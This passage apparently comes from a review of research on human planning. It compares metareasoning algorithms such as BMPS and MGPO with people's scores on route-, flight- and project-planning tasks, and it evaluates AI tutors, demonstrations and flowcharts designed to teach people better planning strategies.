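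Choosing the destination first is a mistake if the routes matter more than the destinations. Consul and colleagues tested this by making the two destinations less variable while leaving the routes unchanged. When the standard deviations were 12 and 15 points for the destinations and 46 for the longest route, the hierarchical version scored 53.63 points, 10% less than the 59.63 scored by ordinary BMPS.

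The hierarchical version did far worse on the maps with a possible 1,500-point loss, averaging −80 points over 5,000 maps. It picks a destination and never reconsiders it, so it can discover the loss but can't avoid it. The researchers therefore added a controller that compares the chosen destination with the next best one after each look and switches when the other becomes more promising. The controller raised the average to 51 points but made no difference on the ordinary maps.

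### When each look gives only a noisy reading

All these methods assume that one look reveals the exact reward. Heindrich and colleagues developed the *meta-greedy policy for partially observable environments* (MGPO) for their flight-planning task, in which looks are noisy. MGPO is a myopic rule that calculates the chance that one more look will change the plan and how much better the new plan would be.

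Suppose someone is planning a flight, and her best route so far has an expected return of 20 points. Another route, through an airport she hasn't checked, has an expected return of 10. She expects 0 points at that airport, with a standard deviation of 20, and checking it gives an estimate that is typically off by about 14 points. MGPO calculates the value of checking the airport in four steps.

**The threshold.** The reading is twice as precise as her present belief, so her new expectation for the airport will be two thirds of the reading. The route through it needs another 10 points to catch up, which requires a reading of 15. In general, the threshold is

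t = (1 + τ<sub>i</sub>/τ<sub>obs</sub>)(r<sub>alt</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) + μ<sub>i</sub>

where τ<sub>i</sub> and τ<sub>obs</sub> are the precisions of her belief and of the reading, r<sub>alt</sub> is the expected return of the best route that avoids the airport, r<sub>i</sub> that of the best route through it, and μ<sub>i</sub> the reward she expects there. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so here t = 1.5 × 10 + 0 = 15.

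The reading depends on both how good the airport is and how far off the estimate is. Together, these give it a standard deviation of 24.5 points, so the chance of a reading above 15 is 27%.

Readings above 15 average 30. Such a reading raises the airport's expected reward to 20 and the route's expected return to 30, which is 10 points better than her current plan. Multiplying 10 points by 27% gives an expected gain of 2.7.

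**The cost.** If a look costs 1 point, its estimated VOC is 1.7.

MGPO repeats this for every airport and chooses the one with the highest value. For an airport already on the best route, it instead calculates how low the reading would have to be for her to abandon that route.

Because the rule is myopic, it can stop too early when one reading is too unreliable to change the plan but several together would be enough. Heindrich and colleagues therefore multiply the expected gain by 1 − w and the cost by w, and choose w by Bayesian optimisation. At w = 0.5, MGPO stops exactly when the ordinary myopic rule would. At w = 0.25, it continues as if each look had a third of its actual cost. Because all looks have the same cost, this weighting changes when planning stops but not how MGPO ranks the looks, so it can still pick the wrong airport to look at first.

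MGPO was tested on 5,000 maps of each of the four types from Consul and colleagues' study, but with noisy readings. It was compared with a myopic rule that replaces the continuous range of possible readings with four values, and with PO-UCT, a tree search that simulates sequences of future looks before choosing the next one. The table gives the scores for maps with two destinations and the average time each method took to choose one look.

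| Method | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGPO | 104.75 | 118.97 | 0.03 |
| Myopic rule with four values | 103.69 | 115.47 | 4.89 |
| Tree search, 10 steps | −135.95 | 55.00 | 0.02 |
| Tree search, 100 steps | 98.11 | 114.94 | 0.22 |
| Tree search, 1,000 steps | 102.23 | 115.46 | 3.22 |
| Tree search, 5,000 steps | 100.66 | 117.41 | 14.19 |

MGPO had the highest score in all eight combinations of map type and cost, and its overall advantage over each alternative was statistically significant but small. At λ = 1 with two destinations, it beat the other myopic rule by only 1%. Searching further ahead did not reliably help, since tree search with 5,000 steps scored lower than with 1,000 in this condition. Tree search with 10 steps was the only alternative as fast as MGPO, but it scored too low to be useful.

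### The time spent choosing what to think about

The RR-score subtracts λ for every look but nothing for the time the computer takes to choose each look. If MGPO and the largest tree search each took forty looks, the score would subtract 40λ for both, even though MGPO would take 1.2 seconds to choose its looks and the tree search about nine and a half minutes.

The score leaves out the computation used to choose planning operations. This is mostly harmless for a benchmark of human planning, because the benchmark is meant to show how good a sequence of operations can be, and people aren't expected to find that sequence by running a tree search in their heads. But a high score doesn't show that the whole process was efficient. If each planning operation took one second, a machine using the largest tree search would spend 93% of its time choosing which operations to perform, compared with 3%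 using MGPO.

Callaway and colleagues simulated an emergency in which choosing what to compute also takes time. A tornado is approaching, and a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. She loses 1 point for each city she evacuates and 20 points for each city the tornado hits that she did not evacuate. She has one supercomputer, and each simulation of the tornado's effect on a city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The longer she spends choosing which city to simulate, the less time she has to run simulations.

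BMPS took about 3 milliseconds to choose among 30 cities. Even at a deliberately pessimistic 3.6 seconds per choice, the choices would take up the time of at most one simulation. With 15-minute simulations, for example, the manager could run 95 instead of 96. In tests, BMPS led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, which takes almost no time to work out. The researchers did not count the time BMPS needs to learn its weights. Leaving it out is reasonable if the manager will reuse the weights in many emergencies, but not if she needs them only once.

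### Better strategies than the benchmark

If an algorithm finds a strategy that averages 109 points, the optimal strategy must average at least 109, apart from sampling error in the simulations. A benchmark found by approximation is therefore a lower bound on the optimum. People who score below the benchmark fall short of optimal planning by at least the difference, and people who match it may still have room to improve.

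Two benchmarks were well below what was possible. On the maps with the 1,500-point loss, ordinary BMPS averaged 39 points, while the hierarchical version with switching averaged 51. The hierarchical version can use only some of the strategies available to ordinary BMPS, so ordinary BMPS had failed to find the best one. Without the hierarchical version, researchers might have mistaken 39 points for the optimum.

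Heindrich and colleagues found a similar gap between two versions of their own algorithm. The benchmark in their experiment with people was an early version of MGPO that left out the weight w and underestimated how much a reading could vary. In the flight example, this version would have used a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 24.5 and valued the look at 0.7 points instead of 2.7, before subtracting the cost. The current version scores 5.61 points more on average on maps of the same size, a large difference given that the benchmark's median score in the experiment was between 22 and 23 points. Someone who planned as well as the early version would have matched the benchmark but scored well below the best known strategy.

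Researchers can also calculate an upper bound on the optimal score, because no strategy can beat a planner who sees every reward for free. In the two-route example, this bound is 4.375 points and the optimum at λ = 1 is 2.875, so the bound can be far too high. For Consul and colleagues' maps with two destinations, a rough calculation that treats the ten routes to each destination as independent gives a bound of about 140 points. The best discovered strategy scores 112, so the optimum could be anywhere between 112 and about 140.

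Methods that come closer to an exact solution would narrow this range. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies have used myopic or other approximate solutions, small numbers of belief states, or both. It develops methods for substantially larger problems but applies them to *bandit* tasks, in which a person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds. Planning a route is harder in one respect, because inspecting one location can change the value of many routes.

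## How people's planning compares with the benchmark

Without a tutor, people have gained between 14% and 80% as much from planning as the benchmark strategy, depending on the task. They did best on maps with twelve locations and worse on maps with 36 or more. On the larger maps, they may fall even further short of the best possible strategy, because the benchmark may not be optimal there.

### Small maps with a fee for each click

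The 51 people in Callaway and colleagues' first experiment averaged 6.54 points per map, 70% of the optimal 9.33. On 98.6% of the maps, they took the best route given the rewards they had revealed, so almost all of the 2.79-point gap must have come from revealing the wrong locations or stopping at the wrong time.

People's rationality quotient, the share of the highest available value of computation (VOC) that their choices achieved, was 86.8%. This figure and the 70% describe the same loss of 2.79 points. The loss is 30% of 9.33 points but only 13.2% of the summed VOCs, because the sum counts the remaining gain again at each choice. If the researchers pooled all the choices, that sum was about 21 points per map. The 70% is therefore the better measure of how much of the benefit of planning people obtained.

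People made a suboptimal choice 45% of the time. In 65.5% of these cases they clicked on one location when the optimal strategy was to click on another, in 28.3% they stopped too early, and in 6.3% they stopped too late. Early stops made up about 13% of all choices (0.45 × 0.283), but they affected a larger share of maps because a person makes several choices per map and stops only once. If people made three clicks and one stop per map, they stopped too early on about half of the maps.

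People also differed widely. One person's choices never matched the optimal strategy, and another's matched it 80.8% of the time. Individual quotients ranged from 0% to 98.5%, and most were high. They averaged 80.0%, lower than the overall 86.8%, probably because people who stopped almost at once made few choices and so barely affected the overall figure.

In a second experiment, 53 people planned on maps where the rewards grew or shrank with distance. One group's rewards ranged from −4 to 4 points at the first step and from −48 to 48 at the third, and the other group had the reverse order. The groups averaged 31.3 and 25.1 points respectively, each about 80% of the optimum. The first group made 95% of its first clicks on an end location, where its largest rewards were, compared with 0.3% for the second group. People who found the highest possible reward at an end location then stopped 81.6%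 of the time, as the optimal strategy does.

### Small maps with a delay for each click

Several of the same researchers later ran four experiments with a three-second delay instead of a fee. In the first, 95 people planned 25 routes on a map with 16 hidden locations. On average, they earned 0.92 points less than the best strategy with the same number of clicks and 4.94 points more than random clicking. If random clicking also used the same number of clicks, people achieved 84% of the possible improvement over it.

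This 84% can't be compared directly with the 70% from the experiment with fees. It leaves out any loss from planning too much or too little, and stopping too early was one of the main mistakes when people paid fees. The task also prevented some errors by letting people click only on locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed.

In the second experiment, 298 people chose among four routes of five steps each. Depending on the group, large gains and losses could occur only at the first location of each route, only at the last, or anywhere. The best strategy is to compare the first locations of all the routes when large gains and losses occur only there, and to follow one route to its end before trying another when they occur only at the last location. When they can occur anywhere, the best strategy is to continue along whichever route looks most promising. People's clicks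 followed the appropriate pattern in all three groups, so they were not using one fixed search rule.

Some differences between people may reflect different costs of planning. In the first experiment, people who clicked less kept more closely to the most promising route. As λ rises, the optimal strategy changes in the same way, because exploring the leading route is most likely to lead to a quick decision. When λ is low, it is worth exploring other routes in case one is exceptionally good. Someone who makes four clicks and someone who makes twelve may therefore both be planning well, if the first dislikes waiting more.

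### A preference for planning forwards

People tend to look at locations in the order they would visit them. On Callaway and colleagues' first set of maps, the first and second steps of a route were equally good places to look, yet people preferred the first, by 72.6% to 10.0%. After finding a large reward there, they usually looked at the next step, whereas the optimal strategy was to skip ahead to one of the two end locations.

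The third experiment with delays let 291 people click anywhere. On maps where all locations had the same range of rewards, 92.4% of clicks were on a location directly after one the person had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. This preference for planning forwards did little harm, because the best forward-only strategy earns almost as much as the best strategy overall. When the largest rewards were at the end, most people began there.

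The fourth experiment used a more realistic task. Acting as travel agents, 93 people planned a road trip between two cities and had to type a city's name to see its hotel price. They looked up a city before looking up any city that led to it only 7.2% of the time. They did this more often when it was more useful, so their preference for following routes forward was strong but not absolute.

People may have planned forwards in the experiments out of habit, because doing so suits ordinary life. A traveller often doesn't know which places she can reach until she has thought about the earlier stages, and it is usually easier to imagine what an action will lead to than to work out which action would lead to a given result. Another possibility is that thinking about later steps takes more effort, as in Felso's model with a depth cost. Whatever the reason, people who plan forwards can lose almost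 nothing on one map and much more on another.

### Larger maps

Consul and colleagues had compared algorithms on maps with two to five destinations, and they also tested people on these maps. Everyone lost 1 point per click and planned 15 routes after five practice maps. The researchers report 78 recruits for each number of destinations, but they give only one average age and one count of women, so 78 may be the total for all four.

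The table compares people's average scores with those of the discovered strategy (hierarchical BMPS) and a program that looked at random locations. It also includes a calculated score for a simple rule, which is to look at every destination once and fly to the best one by any route.

| Destinations | People | Random looks | Simple rule | Discovered strategy | People's share of discovered strategy's score |
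|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.42 | 52.73 | 60 | 108.79 | 42% |
| 3 | 88.06 | 80.05 | 99 | 150.63 | 58% |
| 4 | 39.32 | 89.31 | 131 | 178.98 | 22% |
| 5 | 124.89 | 101.15 | 161 | 206.45 | 60% |

People scored lower than a strategy of looking at random in two of the four cases, and lower than the simple rule in all four. With two destinations, the simple rule takes only two clicks and would have earned about 15 points more than people did.

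The individual averages are less reliable than they look. Scores on the maps with two destinations vary so much that, if everyone in a group saw the same 15 maps, the choice of maps alone would give the group's average a standard error of about 25 points, however many people took part. The 7-point deficit against random looks with two destinations could therefore easily be chance, and luck may also explain part of the strange drop to 39 points with four destinations. The shortfall against the discovered strategy is much harder to attribute to luck, because it is between 63 and 140 points in all four cases.

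### People who did not click

Consul and colleagues excluded anyone who made no clicks on more than half of the test maps, reasoning that they were probably rushing through the task. This removed only 3 people from the experiment in the table, but 22 of 48 from the experiment on the maps with a possible 1,500-point loss. The average of −80 points comes from the remaining 26.

If the 22 people never clicked and so scored about −100 points each, including them would lower the average to −89 and people's share of the possible gain from planning from 14% to about 8%. The published comparison therefore describes people who were willing to plan, and the average for everyone recruited was probably worse.

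The rule also kept some people who may not have been trying. A person could skip 7 of the 15 maps in the first experiment and still be included. If they matched the discovered strategy on the other eight maps with two destinations, they would average 58 points instead of 109. A few such people in each group could account for a good part of the shortfall, even if nobody planned badly when they did plan.

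It is also doubtful that all 22 people were inattentive. Each click on the risky maps carried a fee of 10 points, and the destinations were worth 0, 25, 75 or 100 points. Looking at one destination raised the expected return by 18.75 points, a net gain of 8.75. Checking the dangerous location on the chosen route was far more useful, because it had a one in ten chance of revealing a loss of 1,500 points. The planner could then switch to another destination, where the average loss from this danger was 150 points. The check was therefore worth 0.1 × (1,500 − 150) − 10 = 125 points.

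However, people had to know where the danger was to see the value of that look. The instructions gave the range of possible rewards, and there were five practice maps. Someone who took one route on each practice map without checking the dangerous location had a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of never encountering the loss. They could then reasonably have decided that clicking was hardly worth the fee. The benchmark strategy, by contrast, was computed from the exact probabilities.

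Consul and colleagues later tested another 42 people on the same kind of map, again without a tutor. These participants averaged −103 points, about what a person would get by acting without planning. The standard error was about 27 points, so this result is consistent with the earlier −80, and neither group shows much benefit from planning.

### When each look is unreliable

Heindrich and colleagues recruited 330 people for their flight-planning task with noisy looks and split them into three groups. One group practised on 12 maps without a tutor and then planned flights on 10 more, with each look deducting about 0.05 points. Its median score was 11.46, about half the benchmark strategy's 22.70 on the same maps. That is probably about 40% of what the current version of MGPO would have earned.

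Most people first looked at the airports where an estimate was less useful. The rewards had a standard deviation of 5 points at the nearest airports and 20 at the farthest. A single noisy estimate typically changes the expected reward by about 1.7 points at a near airport and about 16 at a far one. People began with a near airport on 64% of the test maps. Only 16% of them usually planned backwards from the destinations, as the benchmark does, and the preference for planning forwards lost them points.

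The middle half of the untutored scores covered a range of 19.68 points. The benchmark's scores had a similar range of 21.25 points, although it used the same strategy throughout. The range of untutored scores is therefore not strong evidence that some people planned much better than others, since most of the variation in both cases could come from differences between the maps.

### Why people do worse on larger maps

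People obtained 70% to 80% of the possible gain on small maps with fees, and 14% to 60% on larger ones. Map size may be part of the reason, but the experiments also differed in their rewards, costs, instructions and amount of practice. In Consul and colleagues' first experiment, which comes closest to varying only the size, people's share of the discovered strategy's score did not decline steadily as destinations were added. It went from 42% to 58%, then 22%, then 60%.

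A second possibility is that the researchers set λ too low. Participants in one of Consul and colleagues' experiments earned about $6.90 an hour, including bonuses. Ten points were worth one cent, so a second of their time was worth about 1.9 points. If a click took one second, that time raised its cost from 1 point to about 3.

This might justify somewhat less planning, but it doesn't explain the low scores. At 3 points per click, looking at two destinations and flying to the better one would still earn 56 points, more than people earned even when the fee was only 1 point. A uniform cost also can't explain why Heindrich and colleagues' participants began with the nearest airports, since looking at a far airport used up the same number of points and was much more informative.

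Larger maps also require mental work that the score leaves out. Revealed rewards stayed on the screen, but people had to drag and zoom to see everything, and had to compare 20 to 50 routes instead of six. They may have overlooked good routes, or looked at fewer locations to avoid the arithmetic. Consul and colleagues accept that this unscored work could explain part of the shortfall, although they think people also chose their planning operations badly. An experiment that displayed the best route found so far would help separate these explanations.

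The preference for planning forwards is only a partial explanation. Depth-first search also plans forwards, and it scored 75 points on the maps with two destinations, while people scored 45. However, the researchers had tuned its stopping rule to those maps, whereas people had to decide for themselves when to stop.

Knowledge of the map is probably more important. In Callaway and colleagues' second experiment, the instructions explained how large the rewards were at each step. People also saw ten practice maps with every reward visible, then had to pass a quiz. With this preparation, almost everyone looked in the right place first. In the experiments on large maps, people had to learn more of this from experience, often on only a few practice maps.

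Practice can teach people the outline of a good strategy but not the details. In another of Consul and colleagues' experiments, about 40 people practiced without tutoring on 15 maps with ten destinations each. On the test maps, they began by looking at a destination 94% of the time and averaged 177 points. But once they were planning how to reach a destination, only 18% of their choices matched the discovered strategy. It was probably easier to see where to begin than in Heindrich and colleagues' task, because the destinations varied at least twenty times as much as the first locations, compared with four times in that task.

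### Learning from experience

A small map can also be difficult if the best strategy is unfamiliar. He and Lieder designed their maze so that people were unlikely to know the best strategy beforehand. The 349 participants received few instructions and had to discover the fees, but they knew what score the best strategy could achieve. Each participant planned 120 routes. Only 0.79% of participants used the best strategy on the first route, and 28.57% used it on the last.

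About 100 people had therefore found a strategy that nobody had taught them, while about 250 had not, even after 120 attempts with immediate feedback. Average scores rose significantly over the experiment. The maze is small enough for researchers to calculate the optimum exactly, so its size alone can't explain poor planning.

He and Lieder suggest that people discover strategies by *metacognitive reinforcement learning*, in which they learn what to think about from how well their earlier plans turned out. Their model describes each possible click by 63 features, such as how uncertain the reward is and how often the person has looked there before. Each feature has a weight, and the weights determine how likely the person is to make each click. After every route, the model adjusts the weights to make clicks that led to good results more likely. In simulations, the model found the best strategy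 without starting with it.

The researchers compared this reinforcement learning model with two other accounts of learning. In one, people choose from a list of 79 existing strategies according to how well each has worked. In the other, they form mental habits, so that a click becomes more likely each time they make it, whatever the result. Among the learning models, reinforcement learning best explained the behavior of about 61% of people, habit formation 39%, and choosing from the list less than 1%. The list-based model was at a disadvantage because its list contained only an approximation of the best strategy.

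When He and Lieder fitted the reinforcement models to people's clicks, the models reached the best strategy more slowly than people did. Perhaps some participants worked out the structure of the maze, for example that only one branch began with a gain, and changed their strategy all at once. The habit model would explain why many others made so little progress. If someone repeats a click only because she has made it before, further practice will reinforce a poor strategy as readily as a good one.

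## Whether people can be taught to score higher

A person may score badly because she has reached the limits of her attention and memory, or because she is using a poor strategy when she could carry out a better one. Training can help tell these explanations apart. A short lesson can replace a poor strategy but wouldn't remove fixed limits, so if people score much higher after training, they must already have been capable of a better strategy. A failed lesson is weaker evidence of a fixed limit, because the teaching may have been poor.

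People learn slowly from practice alone. In the maze with one good branch, about 70% of people had still not found the best strategy after 120 routes. People see the result of a route only after a series of clicks, and that result depends partly on luck, so they can't easily tell which click was a mistake.

### Feedback on each click

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tested a computer tutor that gives feedback on how people plan instead of on where they go. After every click, the program calculates how many points the person can expect to lose by it:

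loss(b, c) = max<sub>c′</sub> Q\*(b, c′) − Q\*(b, c)

The loss is the expected score after the best operation available in belief state b, minus the expected score after the operation c that the participant chose. If the loss is zero, she can continue immediately. Otherwise she has to wait for 2 + a × loss seconds, and the screen shows which locations she should have clicked on, or that she should have stopped. Stopping too early also leads to a wait.

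The researchers chose *a* so that someone who set off without planning waited 42 seconds. The optimal strategy earns about 40 points on these maps, so *a* is about one second per point. Suppose someone has found the highest possible reward, 48 points, at the end of a route and then clicks on another location along the same route. The click can't change her plan and loses her 1 point, so she waits three seconds.

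The more usual feedback is about a person's actions. In this study, it showed people whether their first move was on the best route, given all the rewards on the map. Such feedback can penalise good planning. If a person finds 48 points on the left and sensibly stops looking, she may read that she should have gone right, because a route she had no reason to check was slightly better.

Callaway and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback with practice alone. People trained on ten maps and then took a test without feedback. The table gives average test scores on a scale where 0 is the average score for a random route and 100 is the score of the optimal strategy. On maps too large for an exact solution, 100 is the score of a good approximation to that strategy.

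| Test | People | Feedback on planning | Feedback on actions | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step maps, largest rewards at the end | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Three-step maps, same range of rewards everywhere | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Five-step maps, straight after training | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step maps, a day later | 248 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Road trip | 710 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

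On the three-step maps with the largest rewards at the end, feedback on planning raised the average score by 17 points compared with practice alone. This difference was 0.59 times the typical spread of individual scores (*Cohen's d*). Feedback on actions had no detectable benefit.

The tutor's whole effect came from getting people to look at the end of a route first. People who received feedback on their planning did this on 97.7% of the test maps, compared with 66.1% for people who only practiced. Planning backwards was worth an estimated 67 points, which implies that the practice group's average of 77 combines people who scored close to 100 with people who scored about 30. The scores did form two clusters, so the tutor seems to have helped a minority a great deal and most people very little.

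A good explanation of the task might work about as well as a tutor's feedback. In an earlier experiment on maps with the same rewards, the instructions stated how large the rewards were at each step, and 95% of first clicks were on an end location without any tutor. A control group given this explanation instead of feedback would show how much the feedback adds.

When every location had the same range of rewards, the tutor raised the average score by 18 points (d = 0.61), although the use of near-optimal strategies rose only from 0.6% to 16.8%. If those strategies earned 100 points where people would otherwise have earned 59, the increase in their use would account for less than 7 of the 18 points. The rest must have come from improvements to less sophisticated strategies.

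Callaway and colleagues also tested the two parts of the feedback separately, with 417 people. Waiting penalties and information together raised the average from 75.8 points without feedback to 87.5. People who received only penalties averaged 77.7 and those who received only information averaged 71.8, and neither result differed significantly from practice without feedback. The researchers conclude that both parts are critical. If the separate effects simply added up, people who received both would have averaged 73.7 points, 13.8 fewer than they did. But the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 8 points for this difference, so there is only moderate evidence that each part depends on the other.

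### Remembering a strategy and using it elsewhere

The five-step maps tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a larger problem. People now routed an aeroplane and lost 3 points per click instead of 1, but the largest rewards were still at the end. People who had trained with feedback on planning scored 17 points more than those who had only practised (d = 0.44).

In another experiment, people came back for the same test a day later, and the advantage was 24 points (d = 0.69). About 16% of people did not return, but the proportion was similar in all groups, so selective dropout probably does not explain the result. However, a day is a short time, and the strategy is simple enough to remember in one sentence. A more complicated strategy might well fade faster.

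The road trip was a harder test of transfer. People had to reach a city with an airport as cheaply as possible, and could look up a city's hotel prices by typing its name. Each search took four seconds and cost a dollar. Hotels cost between $100 and $380 in airport cities and between $130 and $145 elsewhere, so it made sense to check the airport cities first. Before this task, people read that the earlier game was a metaphor for life, and had to describe how they could apply its lesson to planning a road trip.

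Even with that hint, the advantage over practice alone shrank to 8 points (d = 0.18). The advantage over feedback on actions was 3 points and not statistically significant. Nearly everyone in the tutored group had learned to plan backwards during training, but they checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of the road trips, compared with 39% in the practice group. Callaway and colleagues think the effect would probably be no larger in everyday life, because it was easy to guess that two tasks in the same online experiment were related.

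In a follow-up experiment, people also transferred the taught strategy to an environment where it was not especially effective. It did no particular harm there, so we can't tell how quickly they would have dropped a strategy that lost them points. The result suggests that they had learned a fixed procedure from the tutor rather than the habit of checking where the important rewards are. The researchers think this problem should be solved before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

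### Demonstrations on larger maps

A tutor that penalises each mistake needs the value of every possible click, which researchers could calculate exactly only for small maps. For larger maps, Consul and colleagues showed people a program carrying out the discovered strategy. An earlier study had found such demonstrations as effective as immediate feedback.

They recruited 168 people to plan flights on a map with ten destinations. Each of four groups received different training:

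- One group watched ten demonstrations of the strategy discovered for this map. Three were about choosing a destination, three were about planning the way there, and four showed the complete strategy.
- Another group watched demonstrations on a map with two destinations, the largest version that ordinary BMPS could handle.
- A third group used the feedback tutor on a three-step map.
- The last group practised on the large map without a tutor.

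On the 15 test maps, people who had watched the strategy for the large map averaged 204 points, compared with 177 for those who had practised (d = 0.30). The group with the feedback tutor averaged 167. Neither this tutor nor the demonstrations on the smaller map led to significantly better scores than practice.

The feedback tutor worked on the five-step maps but failed in Consul and colleagues' experiment, probably because it mainly teaches people to look at a destination first. In that experiment, people who had only practised already did this 94% of the time, so they had little to gain from the lesson. Their weakness was planning the route to the destination, and three of the ten demonstrations were specifically about that.

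The second experiment used the maps with a possible 1,500-point loss. The researchers recruited 201 people and kept 169 after excluding those who rarely clicked. People who had watched demonstrations of the strategy that switches destinations averaged −27 points, and people who had practised alone averaged −103 (d = 0.51). Acting without planning would earn about −100 points and the best strategy about 50, so the demonstrations gave people roughly half of the possible gain. That estimate is imprecise because the −27 average has a standard error of 18 points.

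Another group watched the version of the strategy that never switches and averaged −94 points. Even a computer carrying out that version averages only −80 points, so a perfect pupil would have gained very little from these lessons. The strategy that the algorithm discovers limits how much teaching can help.

### Turning a strategy into a flowchart

People can also follow written instructions without learning a strategy first. The algorithms don't produce anything that a person could read, because their output is a value for each operation in each of millions of belief states. Skirzyński and colleagues developed a program called *AI-Interpret* to replace these values with a few yes-or-no questions. It works in five steps:

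1. It runs the optimal strategy on 64 maps and records each click, along with what the planner knew at the time.
2. It describes the clicks using a list of 14,206 possible features, such as whether the location is at the end of a route or whether the last reward revealed was 48.
3. It sorts similar clicks into about 20 clusters.
4. It searches for a simple logical rule that is true of the strategy's clicks and false of worse ones. The rule may combine at most five features at a time.
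5. It simulates the rule on 100,000 maps. If the rule earns less than about 70% of the original strategy's score, the program discards the cluster that is hardest to describe and searches again.

The last step lets the program drop part of the strategy to keep the rule simple. The researchers then translated each rule by hand into everyday questions and improved the wording after testing it on people.

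One flowchart was for maps with the largest rewards at the first step. It amounts to looking at all three first locations and then setting off. The best of the three rewards averages 31.5 points, and looking deducts 3, which leaves 28.5. A planner who stopped looking as soon as they found 48 points at one location would save 0.7 looks on average, but the rule still earns 94% of the optimal score.

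The table shows the results of the first three experiments. The flowchart's own score is what a person would earn on average by following it perfectly. People's scores are medians, and the percentages are shares of the optimal score.

| Largest rewards | Flowchart's own score | People without flowchart | People with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the last step | 39.17 (98%) | 33.25 (83%) | 36.80 (92%) |
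| At the first step | 28.47 (94%) | 22.85 (76%) | 24.45 (81%) |
| Same range everywhere | 7.03 (75%) | 4.00 (43%) | 6.20 (67%) |

The experiments included 157, 146 and 119 people after exclusions. The improvement was significant on the first and third types of map but not on the second (p = 0.14), where people's habit of looking at the nearest locations already worked well.

The percentage gain is largest on the third type of map, but even perfect use of that flowchart falls a quarter short of the optimal score. In the earlier experiment with a fee for each click, people who had no training averaged 6.54 points on such maps, more than the median person with a flowchart. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how well the comparison group plans. This doesn't show that the flowchart was useless, because the two experiments used different samples and instructions.

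People with the flowchart could use it throughout the test and never had to plan without it afterwards, so these trials tested a decision aid, not learning. They also earned larger bonuses for following the flowchart, while people without one earned more for scoring well. This difference makes it unsurprising that the flowchart group's clicks agreed with the flowchart more often, by 20 to 27 percentage points. The higher scores are better evidence that the flowchart helped, particularly because that group wasn't directly paid for them.

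In the fourth experiment, 440 people were given either a flowchart or feedback on their actions. The median score was 20.10 with the flowchart and 14.25 with the feedback. The flowchart again gave no advantage on maps with the largest rewards at the first step. Comparing the flowchart with feedback on planning would have been more informative, because Callaway and colleagues found that feedback on actions was no better than practice.

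### The flight-planning tutor

In *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023), Heindrich and colleagues first presented a tutor that combines feedback and demonstrations for their flight-planning task with noisy looks. It teaches the strategy that MGPO, the short-sighted rule for noisy looks, finds. The learner chooses between a few possible looks and has to wait after a poor choice. The practice problems gradually become harder, which psychologists call *shaping*.

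The researchers recruited 330 people, excluded 37 and compared three groups. One group trained with the tutor, one practised without a tutor, and one used a dummy tutor that did not teach the discovered strategy. The researchers included the third group to test whether working with any tutor would improve people's scores, for example by making them pay more attention.

| Training | Median score |
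|---|---|
| Tutor | 22.67 |
| Dummy tutor | 14.11 |
| No tutor | 11.46 |

The tutored group's median was about twice that of the untutored group and 8.56 points above that of the dummy group, so most of the improvement came from what the tutor taught. MGPO scored 22.41 points on the maps the tutored group had to solve, which was not significantly different from the group's own score (p = 0.453). Fixed limits therefore can't explain most of the untutored group's shortfall in this task. However, this comparison used the early version of MGPO. The current version would probably score about 28 points, and the tutored group scored roughly 80% of that.

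The tutored group matched MGPO's score although only 32% of its looks matched MGPO's, so different strategies can earn nearly the same score. For example, two people may reach the same good route after checking different airports. The group's most common mistake, checking too many destinations, also had little effect on the score. At a λ of about 0.05, thirty unnecessary looks lower it by only 1.5 points.

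If λ had been 1, the same thirty looks would have deducted 30 points, more than the group's entire score. People might have planned less with λ that high, but their result at 0.05 is no evidence that they would have matched the benchmark. Stopping too early can lose many points even when λ is low, because the person may miss a much better route. A learner who isn't sure when to stop is therefore better off planning too much than too little in this task.

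Some of the extra looks may not have been mistakes, because the early version of MGPO undervalued looking. People who kept looking after that version would have stopped may have been closer to the best strategy than the benchmark was. Agreement with a benchmark is therefore desirable only where the benchmark is right.

### Choosing between projects

All these tasks involve finding a route. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, instead used a project-selection task based on a real case in which an Iranian financial institution had to choose one of five projects. Six experts had rated each project from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and a project's value was a weighted sum of its ratings. The institution had all the ratings in advance, but participants in the experiment had to request them one at a time and could make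 at most five requests.

The researchers derived λ from rough estimates that a consultation costs $5,000 and that $10 million is at stake. With an expected project value of 3.4 points, this gives 5,000 / 10,000,000 × 3.4 = 0.0017, which they rounded to 0.002. Five consultations deduct only 0.01 points in total, so the fee hardly affects the score. Each consultation is valuable because only five are available.

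An adapted version of MGPO found a strategy that is easy to describe. The decision-maker asks the most reliable expert to rate one project on the most important criterion, in this case organisational readiness, which carried almost half of the total weight. If the rating is below 5, the decision-maker asks the same expert about another project. If it is 5, the decision-maker asks a particular second expert to rate the project on the same criterion, chooses the project if that rating is also 5, and otherwise moves on to another project.

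Heindrich and Lieder tested 301 people, who each solved ten practice problems and ten test problems. They again compared a tutor with practice alone and with a dummy tutor that gave random feedback. They reported scores after subtracting the average score of a program that made random requests and dividing by the standard deviation of people's scores.

| Planner | Normalised score | Requests matching the strategy |
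|---|---|---|
| Tutored group | 0.33 | 43% |
| Dummy tutor | 0.02 | 27% |
| No tutor | −0.02 | 25% |
| Discovered strategy | 1.17 | 100% |

Without the tutor, people did no better than a strategy of random requests. People taught by the tutor did significantly better than those who only practiced (d = 0.35), but they achieved only 28% of the discovered strategy's advantage over random requests.

These people agreed with the benchmark more often than the tutored flight planners did, 43% to 32%, yet they fell much further short of its score. The limit of five requests probably explains much of this. A flight planner who looked at an airport unnecessarily lost about 0.05 points and could continue, whereas one pointless question to an expert used up a fifth of the information a person could get.

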